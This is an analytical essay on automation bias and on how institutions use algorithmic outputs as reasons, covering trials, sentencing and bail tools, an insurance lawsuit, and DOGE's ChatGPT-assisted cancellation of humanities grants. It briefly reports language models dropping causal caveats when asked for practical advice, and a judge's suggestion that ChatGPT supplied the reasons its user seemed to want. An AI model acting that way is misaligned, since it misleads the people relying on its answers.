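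Language models might make the problem worse because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but finds no study that tested it directly. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) ran a related experiment without human reviewers, giving four models correlations that could not establish cause and effect. The models declined to infer a cause in at least 91.7 per cent of trials when the request was academic, but in at most 18.3 per cent when it was for practical advice on the same figures. A manager who asks for a recommendation may therefore get one without the warning a researcher would get.

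Clinicians do not always follow a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a model. Their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Physicians with access to the model evidently missed much of what it could offer, perhaps because they distrusted its answers or prompted it poorly.

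*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians copied the chatbot's assessments in real consultations, as part of a randomised trial. If they did, their clinical notes should have differed from those of colleagues who did not have the chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption. The result is reassuring, but it cannot show what would happen when the chatbot is wrong, because a physician who accepts a correct diagnosis without thinking records the same diagnosis as one who works it out.

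### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues asked whether future military officers are more prone to automation bias than civilians. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022 and were aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

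In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the AI was right. When only trials in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and experience of AI, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

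The cadets also responded to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both conditions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets seem to have based their trust on evidence rather than being suspicious of all advice. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group.

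Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the test before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. They averaged 52 per cent in the practice rounds, against 77 per cent for the cadets. That is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have a decent reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of West Point's training from the effect of its selection of students. It is therefore weak evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias.

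The study also reports algorithm aversion, defined as rejecting correct AI advice, in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. This figure is probably too high, because the study appears to count as aversion many cases in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of those rounds, there should be about 519 trials with AI advice in total, and the paper's percentages for cadets are calculated from 516.

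### An experiment in college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) examines real decisions at a selective American university. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores and applications were rising, so the admissions office wanted another signal to help its staff decide which files to read first. The researchers built models that used past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission. Officers saw the result as a score from 1 to 10 beside the application, but no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

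Because deliberately giving some applicants misleadingly low scores would have been unethical, Lee and colleagues relied on predictive multiplicity, in which models that perform about equally well give different predictions for the same person. They trained one model on a single year of applications and another on two years. On a standard measure of how well a model ranks people, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the models achieved 86.9 and 87.8 on the same set of past applicants, but they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see for each applicant.

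They call the quantity they wanted to measure *algorithmic sensitivity*. Let *Y* be 1 if an applicant is admitted and 0 if not, and let *H* and *L* be the higher and lower of the two scores. Algorithmic sensitivity is then the average of

*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)

across the applicants on whom the models disagree. The researchers cannot observe both outcomes for one applicant, but random assignment lets them compare similar groups. A large positive value would mean that some applicants got in because of the office's choice of model.

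The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There was also no sign of an effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best chance of admission. This is surprising if you expect officers under time pressure to follow the score on the screen.

The result is less conclusive than it first appears, because so few applicants succeed. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.0 per cent succeeded when officers saw the lower score and 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends to an effect of about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The experiment rules out officers following the score mechanically, but it does not rule out a modest influence that would matter to applicants.

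Lee and colleagues also tested whether the effect grew as the models disagreed more, and found no consistent pattern. Some signs in that breakdown appear to be reversed. For instance, when the first model's score was three points higher, the paper reports a negative effect, although 5.3 per cent of applicants were admitted when the higher score was shown and 1.6 per cent when the lower one was. Correcting the signs still leaves no steady trend. At a gap of three points, applicants did better with the higher score, but at a gap of five they did better with the lower one, whichever model had produced it.

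The small effect has at least two possible explanations. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it broadly while ignoring differences of a point or two. The experiment cannot distinguish between them. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, and Lee and colleagues take this to show that the scores mattered. But the models were trained to predict the office's own decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody had looked at the scores.

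### Risk scores in Virginia's courts

Judges in Virginia responded to an algorithm's risk scores, which the state's courts began using in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. A low score for a nonviolent offender led to a recommendation against jail or prison, and a high score for a sex offender raised the top of the recommended sentencing range, but judges still made the final decision.

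*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These defendants pose almost the same risk, so a sharp difference in their sentences is good evidence that the algorithm's recommendation caused it. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be imprisoned than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Sex offenders just above their own cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be imprisoned than those just below it, and their sentences were 34 per cent longer.

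But the judges did not always follow the tool's recommendations. Fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion from prison received it. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. After courts adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the tool.

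Judges may show this leniency even when they trust the predictions. They have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable, and the score measured only risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the study, describe the judges' departures as systematic and suggest that the judges had other objectives. Some departures are harder to defend. The 2019 paper found that judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, and that racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

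Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges did not find them useful. That is plausible, because even under ideal conditions the predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, and there was no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

Expertise is the best tested of the possible explanations. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers and 37 among very experienced ones. Experience therefore seems to help, although it can't be randomly assigned, and it did not fully protect even the very experienced readers. The admissions study had no novices for comparison, so we can't tell whether the officers' experience protected them.

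Experiments provide evidence that competing tasks encourage complacency, but neither field study varied the time available per case. The admissions officers were also short of time, so time pressure alone cannot explain the difference between the settings.

How the procedure uses a score may matter more. In Virginia, the official recommendation changed when a score crossed a cut-off, and sentences changed with it. The admissions score came with no recommendation and was one input among essays, references and grades. The sentencing study is strong evidence that recommendations affect judges. But nobody has given the same officials the same scores with and without a cut-off, so the comparison between courts and admissions offices remains a conjecture. Lee and colleagues make the same point about their own study, which varied the score but not the procedure.

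Whether the existence of a correct answer affects acceptance is also untested, though it determines what a study can measure. A mammogram has a correct category, so researchers can count the readers who miss it. People don't agree on whom a college should admit, so Lee and colleagues could measure only whether officers responded to the score. That measure cannot distinguish an officer who ignores every score from one who studies each score and rejects only the bad ones. The experiments also differed in how misleading the advice was. Dratsch and colleagues replaced correct categories with wrong ones, whereas the two admissions scores, when they disagreed, differed by about two points out of ten.

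Access to other information may be just as important. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that child-welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a tool when the displayed score misestimated risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Those workers had information beyond the score, while Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the facts the model had already used. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. But the hotline workers were also trained staff handling real cases, so comparing them with the Zurich students does not isolate the effect of the extra information.

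## How organisations turn an output into a reason

An organisation can make its staff more likely to follow an output without making the output more accurate. It may protect them from blame when they follow it, or require them to explain their decision only when they don't. Pressure from outside critics can also lead officials to rely on calculations, and some officials calculate only after they have decided.

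### Protection from blame

Kentucky offers something close to the comparison that the Virginia and admissions studies lacked, because most of its bail judges were already hearing defendants' risk levels before the state attached a recommendation to those levels. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013.

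Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release. A checklist added points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The employee could also tell the judge this risk level during the call, but did not report the points.

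In June 2011 the state legislature did not change this calculation but began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed only had to give the employee a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 per cent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

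Employees did not have to mention the risk level before June 2011, but afterwards they did, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Better information could therefore explain some of this rise. It could not if every judge had already known the risk levels, because the recommendation depended only on the level.

To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just above and just below the cutoffs between levels. The table shows the percentage-point difference in their chances of lenient bail.

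| Line between levels | Before June 2011 | After June 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate and high (recommendation on one side only, after June 2011) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

At the line between low and moderate, only the level differs. If judges reacted to the level in the same way whenever they heard it, they were already hearing it in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). At the line between moderate and high, the change of 6.2 points excludes existing differences, such as the larger share of people with felony convictions just above the line. Up to 1.6 points of it could still come from judges who had not been hearing the level, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above the line received lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate for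 borderline defendants by 30 to 40 per cent.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge could see that these defendants were low-risk without being told the level, yet their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. This check matters because the comparison at the lines relies on imprecise pre-reform figures, which come from less than three months of data.

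Albright explains the result with a model in which judges care about blame. If a judge releases someone without requiring money and that person commits another offence, the public sees a mistake. If the judge requires money and the defendant cannot pay, nobody can find out whether he would have offended. Suppose that half of defendants asked for money stay in jail, and that a judge gives each detention a weight of 1 and the blame for a release that goes wrong a weight of 10. Requiring money then has an average weight of 0.5, and release has a weight of 10 times the chance of misconduct, so she requires money when that chance exceeds 5 per cent. Now suppose she can reply to critics that she followed the legislature's recommendation, and that this halves the blame. Her cut-off rises to 10 per cent, and she releases a defendant with an 8 per cent chance of misconduct whom she would previously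 have asked for money, even though her estimate of his risk is unchanged.

The model assumes that judges consider only harm to their own reputations and that a recommendation reduces the damage from a visible mistake. Albright did not measure blame, and the evidence for the second assumption is anecdotal. Judges in New York City have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

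Other explanations fit the same figures. The advice came from a legislature, and judges may have followed it out of respect for the law. Departing from it also took a little effort, even if the reason was only two words long. And because "moderate" means only riskier than "low", judges may have concluded from the recommendation that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had thought. This can't easily explain the rise among people with no risk factors, though. Albright's summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis doesn't mention liability and describes the results as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", a broader explanation that the evidence supports better.

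Protecting judges from blame may well have improved their decisions. If they had been detaining people needlessly because nobody counts needless detentions, giving them some cover for releasing people was a sensible correction. But the legislature, not the risk calculation, determined how lenient the correction would be. It recommended against requiring money from defendants who scored below 14, which covered 90 per cent of them. A cutoff of 4 would have matched the judges' earlier practice, and the same checklist is compatible with either cutoff. A judge who says that she followed the algorithm's recommendation is therefore largely citing a policy of requiring money less often. Even with that policy, judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the state advised against it.

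### Reasons required only for disagreement

Many organisations make staff explain why they override an algorithm's output, but not why they follow it. This rule discourages overrides made on a whim and leaves a record that others can check, but it also makes following the output less work than overriding it.

In an invented example, a care coordinator reviews 50 patients a week with the help of software. Accepting its recommendation takes her one minute, and documenting an override takes 20, so overriding it in ten cases adds more than three hours to her week. She will probably override it only when she is very confident and accept it when she has doubts, although a second look may help most in the doubtful cases.

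When an employee overrides the software, the file contains a written reason that an auditor can criticise. If she accepts the recommendation, the file contains only the recommendation itself, which is easy to mistake for a reason. Overrides that went badly are therefore easier to discover than agreements that went badly, which may mislead managers into concluding that staff should override less.

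Paperwork does not always deter staff from overriding an algorithm. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, child-welfare hotline workers rejected many mistaken scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. A numerical target for overrides is a stronger deterrent, because a well-explained override counts against it as much as a careless one.

Such a target is at the centre of a dispute over nH Predict, a tool that projects how many days a patient will need in a rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance arm is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide older Americans with publicly funded health cover. The health news outlet STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per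 cent of the algorithm's projection (summarised by InsuranceNewsNet in *Minnesota judge*).

For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee could not add even one day without missing it. If it applied to an average across patients, she could add days for a slow recovery only when another patient went home early. In either case, the projection would be both a forecast she could compare with the patient's progress and the standard by which her managers judged her work.

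UnitedHealth rejects this account. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the company does not use nH Predict to decide coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what support a patient may need, while coverage decisions depend on Medicare criteria and the terms of the plan.

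Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor might sign every refusal after consulting the Medicare criteria, while the employees who prepare the file and propose a discharge date work to a target based on the projection. The tool would then formally make no coverage decisions but still influence many of them. The target could also have an innocent purpose, since an insurer has good reason to ask why similar patients stay for very different lengths of time. That purpose would not justify ending one patient's stay on the projected day, and Medicare's rules require insurers to consider that patient's circumstances.

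The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They and the plaintiffs who later joined them allege that the tool, nH Predict, overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors and that the insurer wrongfully refused to pay for care. In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims. It let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. Both depend on what the insurer promised its customers. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) restates the argument that members paid premiums for a claims-review service and the insurer substituted nH Predict for it. The court can decide that question without deciding how accurate the tool is, because an insurer that promises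 a review breaks its promise if it supplies only a projection, even an accurate one.

The case is still at the evidence-gathering stage. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group filed its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) on 10 August, and a week later the plaintiffs objected that the company was trying to add a new defence only weeks before that deadline. At that point the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether the allegations were true,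 so the reported target remains an allegation.

### Why exposed officials prefer calculation

Blame and targets explain why an employee follows an output, but not why an agency would want its decisions to come from a calculation. The historian Theodore Porter offered an answer in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), long before machine learning became common in government.

Porter argues that much of the pressure on officials to adopt quantitative methods came from politics, rather than from the methods' success in physics and engineering. Officials with secure authority can justify a decision by their expert judgement, but if outsiders distrust them, critics will suspect favouritism or self-interest. Distrusted officials do better to adopt a fixed rule of calculation and show that they followed it. Porter describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He calls this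 reliance on rules *mechanical objectivity*, in which people trust a conclusion because the procedure left little room for personal judgement.

Porter's best-known evidence is a comparison of American and French state engineers. The United States Army Corps of Engineers built dams and flood defences with public money, and Congress had required since 1936 that the benefits of a flood-control project exceed its costs. Electricity companies, railways and rival federal agencies attacked the Corps's plans. In response, the Corps and its rivals developed increasingly strict and uniform rules for counting costs and benefits. The French engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées were at least as skilled in mathematics and also used economic calculation. But they belonged to a secure and prestigious elite, and they kept more freedom to decide how much weight a calculation should have. Porter also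 describes Victorian actuaries who told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an actuary's judgement about whether an insurance company was sound.

These cases suggest that officials adopt strict rules partly because their position is weak. A rule lets an official answer "did you follow the procedure?" instead of "why did you think this was right?", which is harder to answer in public. The judgement moves to whoever writes the rule, who must decide, for example, how much a day of recreation on a reservoir is worth. Critics may pay less attention to that choice than to the final figure.

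Porter's argument is about why officials adopt such rules, and a rule they adopt to protect themselves can still be a good one. An applicant without connections may reasonably prefer a published formula to the discretion of a well-bred expert. The formula also constrains officials, because they cannot quietly drop it when they dislike the answer. Porter also compares only a few institutions, which differed in many ways besides their exposure to critics.

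Kentucky's elected judges, who can lose office over a single notorious release, fit his account fairly well. But modern risk scores are often harder for critics to check than the older calculations were. A railway company's economists could dispute the Corps's figures line by line. A defendant or job applicant usually can't do that with a commercial model, even though using one still makes the official's procedure look impersonal.

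### Reasons for a choice already made

An official may also use a calculation to justify something she has already decided to do. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, 2019) describes a related wrong, which it calls *agency laundering*. It defines this as obscuring one's own moral responsibility by using a technology or process to take some action, and letting it forestall other people's demands for an explanation when the results are bad. Its examples include the automated evaluation of schoolteachers and risk assessment in sentencing.

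Agency laundering requires that somebody be responsible for the decision and that the tool help that person avoid answering for it. Using a bad tool is not enough. Rubel, Castro and Pham distinguish agency laundering, in which technology obscures who is responsible, from a "responsibility gap", in which a machine acts and no human can fairly be held responsible.

In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that supports research, archives and museums, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The case is a good test because a lawsuit produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony about the decision. Judge Colleen McMahon's May 2026 ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, sets out how the agency reached it.

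President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and several related subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each existing grant's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or none. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, took over the review. Both were in their twenties and had never administered grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and listed some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

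He then turned to grants that the agency's staff had rated as unconnected to DEI. He pasted each grant's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a factual reply of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no and gave a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. The replies went into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale".

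ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered yes for a plan to digitise old radio broadcasts of Boston Pops concerts, on the ground that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. McMahon suggests that Fox's repeated requests may have led ChatGPT to supply the reasons he seemed to want. She cites no test of this, and the words "at all" in the question may be enough to explain the answers. A question that broad can produce a yes for almost any humanities project, much as a modeller can make any decision the optimum of some problem.

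There is strong but incomplete evidence that the answers supported a decision already made. Fox testified that he was looking for additional grants to terminate. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, testified that the aim was to "start afresh". On 1 April McDonald asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Their cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants awarded under the previous administration survived. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because of a perceived link to DEI, so roughly 420 others were on the lists without a perceived link.

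DOGE had other aims, including lower spending, so a "no" from ChatGPT did not have to save a grant. But this meant the answers could add grants to the list and could hardly remove any. The government could not name one case in which Fox read a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. An answer does little to inform an official's decision if she treats only one of the two possible answers as relevant. ChatGPT may still have affected particular grants, since some that staff had rated as unconnected to DEI might otherwise have been kept.

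Whether this was agency laundering depends on the period considered. In April 2025 ChatGPT could not have shielded anybody from the grantees' questions, because the grantees did not know it had been used. In the termination letter that McMahon reproduces, DOGE gave the agency's changed priorities and the President's agenda as its reasons. Even McDonald did not know where the rationales came from. DOGE staff wrote and sent the letters themselves but typed McDonald's name at the bottom. At this stage that signature concealed DOGE's responsibility, a role that Rubel, Castro and Pham attribute to a technology. McMahon calls the signature "a fig leaf" and quotes McDonald's email to Fox conceding that "it's your decision".

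The government used ChatGPT as a defence only in court. It maintained that the cuts were lawful steps to carry out the President's directives and reduce discretionary spending, as WTOP News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). It also suggested that ChatGPT, if anyone, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. That argument failed, but it fits the definition closely. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming an AI system for invented citations in his brief.

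The government faced a further difficulty whether or not ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step", as Fox described them. If they were, he and Cavanaugh had made the real judgements and had to defend them. If the answers were more than that, nobody with knowledge of the humanities had judged those grants. In his deposition, Fox took responsibility for at least one judgement, agreeing that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was related to DEI because it concerned marginalised female voices.

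McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. Cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, the terminations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and Congress had given DOGE no authority over the agency's grants. None of these grounds depends on the use of artificial intelligence, so the result would presumably have been the same if Fox had given the descriptions to interns with the same question. A more accurate classifier would not have made the terminations lawful either, because McMahon held that DOGE had set out to remove disfavoured ideas, and that this mattered regardless of whether the classifications were coherent.

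The plaintiffs had also argued under the Administrative Procedure Act that ending grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. This claim came closest to the question of whether an output can be a sufficient reason, and McMahon declined to rule on it. The case is therefore a precedent against blaming the tool for an unconstitutional choice, but it leaves open whether an agency with proper authority and a lawful criterion could rely on a chatbot's one-line answers.

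McMahon certified a class of affected grantees, permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations and ordered it to rescind the notices, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026). The order does not require the government to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. On the day of the ruling it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The plaintiffs were already pursuing a separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with oral argument due on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

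## What reasoning about a particular case involves

Fox and Cavanaugh ended more than a thousand humanities grants without reading the applications. If they had read them, they would still have had to decide what to look for and what would justify ending a grant. Philosophers since Aristotle have described parts of this reasoning, and their accounts suggest six steps:

1. Establish the facts.
2. Ask whether the category fits.
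3. Identify which considerations bear on this case.
4. Relate them to the purpose of the rule.
5. Hear the person affected.
6. Give reasons that the person can answer.

No single philosopher sets out all six, and officials rarely take them in order. For example, an official may go back to the facts because of something a person says at a hearing.

An invented case helps to show how much of this reasoning an optimised output can supply. A college pays bursaries to students who could not otherwise afford to stay. The college is short of money, so it buys software that predicts each recipient's chance of dropping out, and stops paying anyone who scores above 0.6. Maya scores 0.7, largely because she attended only 60 per cent of her classes.

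### Equity as correction

The classic argument for looking beyond a rule comes from Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are general, but human affairs vary so much that some general statements are true in most cases but not all. A lawmaker who knows this and writes the rule anyway makes no mistake. When the rule gives a bad result in a particular case, someone should correct it by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. Aristotle calls this correction *equity* and compares it to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

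This gives an official less freedom than "use your judgement" would, because she has to argue that the lawmaker would have wanted an exception, and her own dislike of the rule is not enough.

Aristotle had in mind laws whose authors intended something by them. A dropout score has no such author, because developers fitted it to past records and nobody decided that a student who misses 40 per cent of classes should lose her bursary. An administrator who wants to correct the result must therefore ask what the college intended when it created the bursaries and chose the cut-off.

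### From the facts to an answer

Software supplies many of the facts about a case, but not all of them. It combines years of attendance, grades and payments for every student, and it treats each record the same way, which a tired administrator may not. But it doesn't check whether the records are accurate. If the card reader in the chemistry building was broken for three weeks, Maya's attendance figure is too low, and the model's accuracy on other students doesn't correct it.

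Software can also help partly with categories. "Absent" covers both a student who stayed in bed and a student on a hospital placement. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defend casuistry, an old method for such problems, which starts from paradigm cases on which nearly everyone agrees and asks how closely the new case resembles each of them. Both had worked with an American national commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s, and they recalled that its members could usually agree about particular cases while disagreeing about the principles behind them. Software can find the past students whose records most resemble Maya's, or flag a record unlike any other. But it can compare only recorded features, and a person has to decide which resemblances matter.

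Even a correct fact in the right category may not count for or against a decision in the usual way. Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) for *holism* about reasons, the view that a consideration can favour an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If you borrowed a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to her, but not if she stole it from a library. Absences like Maya's normally suggest that a student has lost interest, which counts against paying her. But if Maya missed the classes to work paid shifts, her absences are evidence that she needs the money.

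A points system with fixed weights can't represent such a reversal, but a more flexible model can. Let *A* be 1 if a student has many absences and *W* be 1 if paid work caused them, and let the strength of the case for continuing the bursary be

−2*A* + 3*AW*

Absences then lower the total by 2 when *W* is 0 and raise it by 1 when *W* is 1. So holism does not prove that a model must weigh considerations wrongly. The practical difficulty is that somebody must have thought to record *W*, and some further fact may reverse the effect again. Twenty yes-or-no facts combine in more than a million ways, and no college has a million bursary students to learn from. Most of those combinations will make no difference, but a college cannot tell from its data which of the rare ones do.

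Some philosophers reply to Dancy that a reason, once described more fully, counts the same way in every case. On this view, the reason was always "I borrowed it from its rightful owner". They may be right, but an official would still have to examine the case to find out whether the fuller description applies.

An algorithm's output does not relate these considerations to the rule's purpose. The college's software predicts which students will drop out, and long hours of paid work probably make that more likely. A more accurate model would therefore give Maya a higher score, and the college would stop her bursary partly because she was poor. Developers could build a better objective, for example by estimating how much a bursary improves each student's chance of finishing, but someone first has to notice that the present one works against the purpose of the bursaries.

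The algorithm also produces its output without anyone hearing from Maya, who may be the only person who knows why she missed the classes. But hearings take time and favour articulate people, and some students will lie in them.

Many software tools can supply part of a reason by listing the features that raised a score. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, distinguishes a *causal* explanation, which says what led to a decision, from a *normative* one, which gives the reasons in its favour. "Your attendance was 60 per cent" is causal, and Maya can answer it by disputing the figure. To dispute the policy, she needs to know why the college thinks poor attendance justifies ending a payment to someone who works in order to stay enrolled. If no administrator can tell her, the college may not have a justification.

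Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, makes a related distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Computers excel at *reckoning*, his word for calculation over representations. *Judgement* also requires a commitment to the world that the representations describe, and a willingness to revise them when they are wrong. The administrator who wonders whether the card reader was working treats the attendance record as a claim about Maya that may be false.

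Smith wrote before language models could produce a plausible argument for making an exception. A college could now ask a model to question a record or discuss the purpose of a bursary, so the six steps can't be clearly divided between people and machines. The college could assess the model's argument, whereas a score of 0.7 gives it no argument to assess. For Smith, it would still matter whether the system was committed to getting Maya's case right or only produced text of the right kind.

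### What the person judged can claim

The argument for contextual reasoning so far has been that it can lead to better decisions. Several philosophers also argue that the person being judged is owed something, even when the prediction is sound.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a woman injured by a cab at night. Red Cab owns six of every ten cabs in town, Green Cab owns the rest, and there is no other evidence. The cab probably belonged to Red Cab, yet most people feel that a court should not make the company pay. Thomson explains that the market share has no causal connection to this accident. A witness who saw a red cab would supply *individualised evidence*, because the cab's colour would have caused her belief.

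Maya's score largely reflects what happened to other students with similar records. But Thomson's standard is hard to apply to predictions, because an event that has not happened has left no traces. An application to transfer to another college would come closest to meeting it, because the plan behind the application could cause Maya to leave. The standard is also more compelling when an institution blames or punishes someone than when it distributes money.

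In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that decision-makers can use statistics and still treat people as individuals. He asks them to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and not to treat her future choices as if her group membership determined them. The college could consult the score and still meet this standard if it also considered that Maya has passed every exam while working nights.

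In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), Renée Jorgensen is concerned with how the burdens of law enforcement fall on people. She argues that citizens should be able to anticipate which facts the authorities will use to predict crime, and to avoid suspicion through their choices. Virginia's sentencing tool fits this standard poorly, because a young defendant cannot change his age.

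Vredenburgh grounds her right to explanation in what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and getting mistakes corrected afterwards. People need these abilities most in institutions that have power over them and they can't realistically avoid, such as courts, schools and employers. One of her examples is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify ineffective teachers. It relied on a complex proprietary model, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. They couldn't show that the model had made a mistake or learn what they should have done differently.

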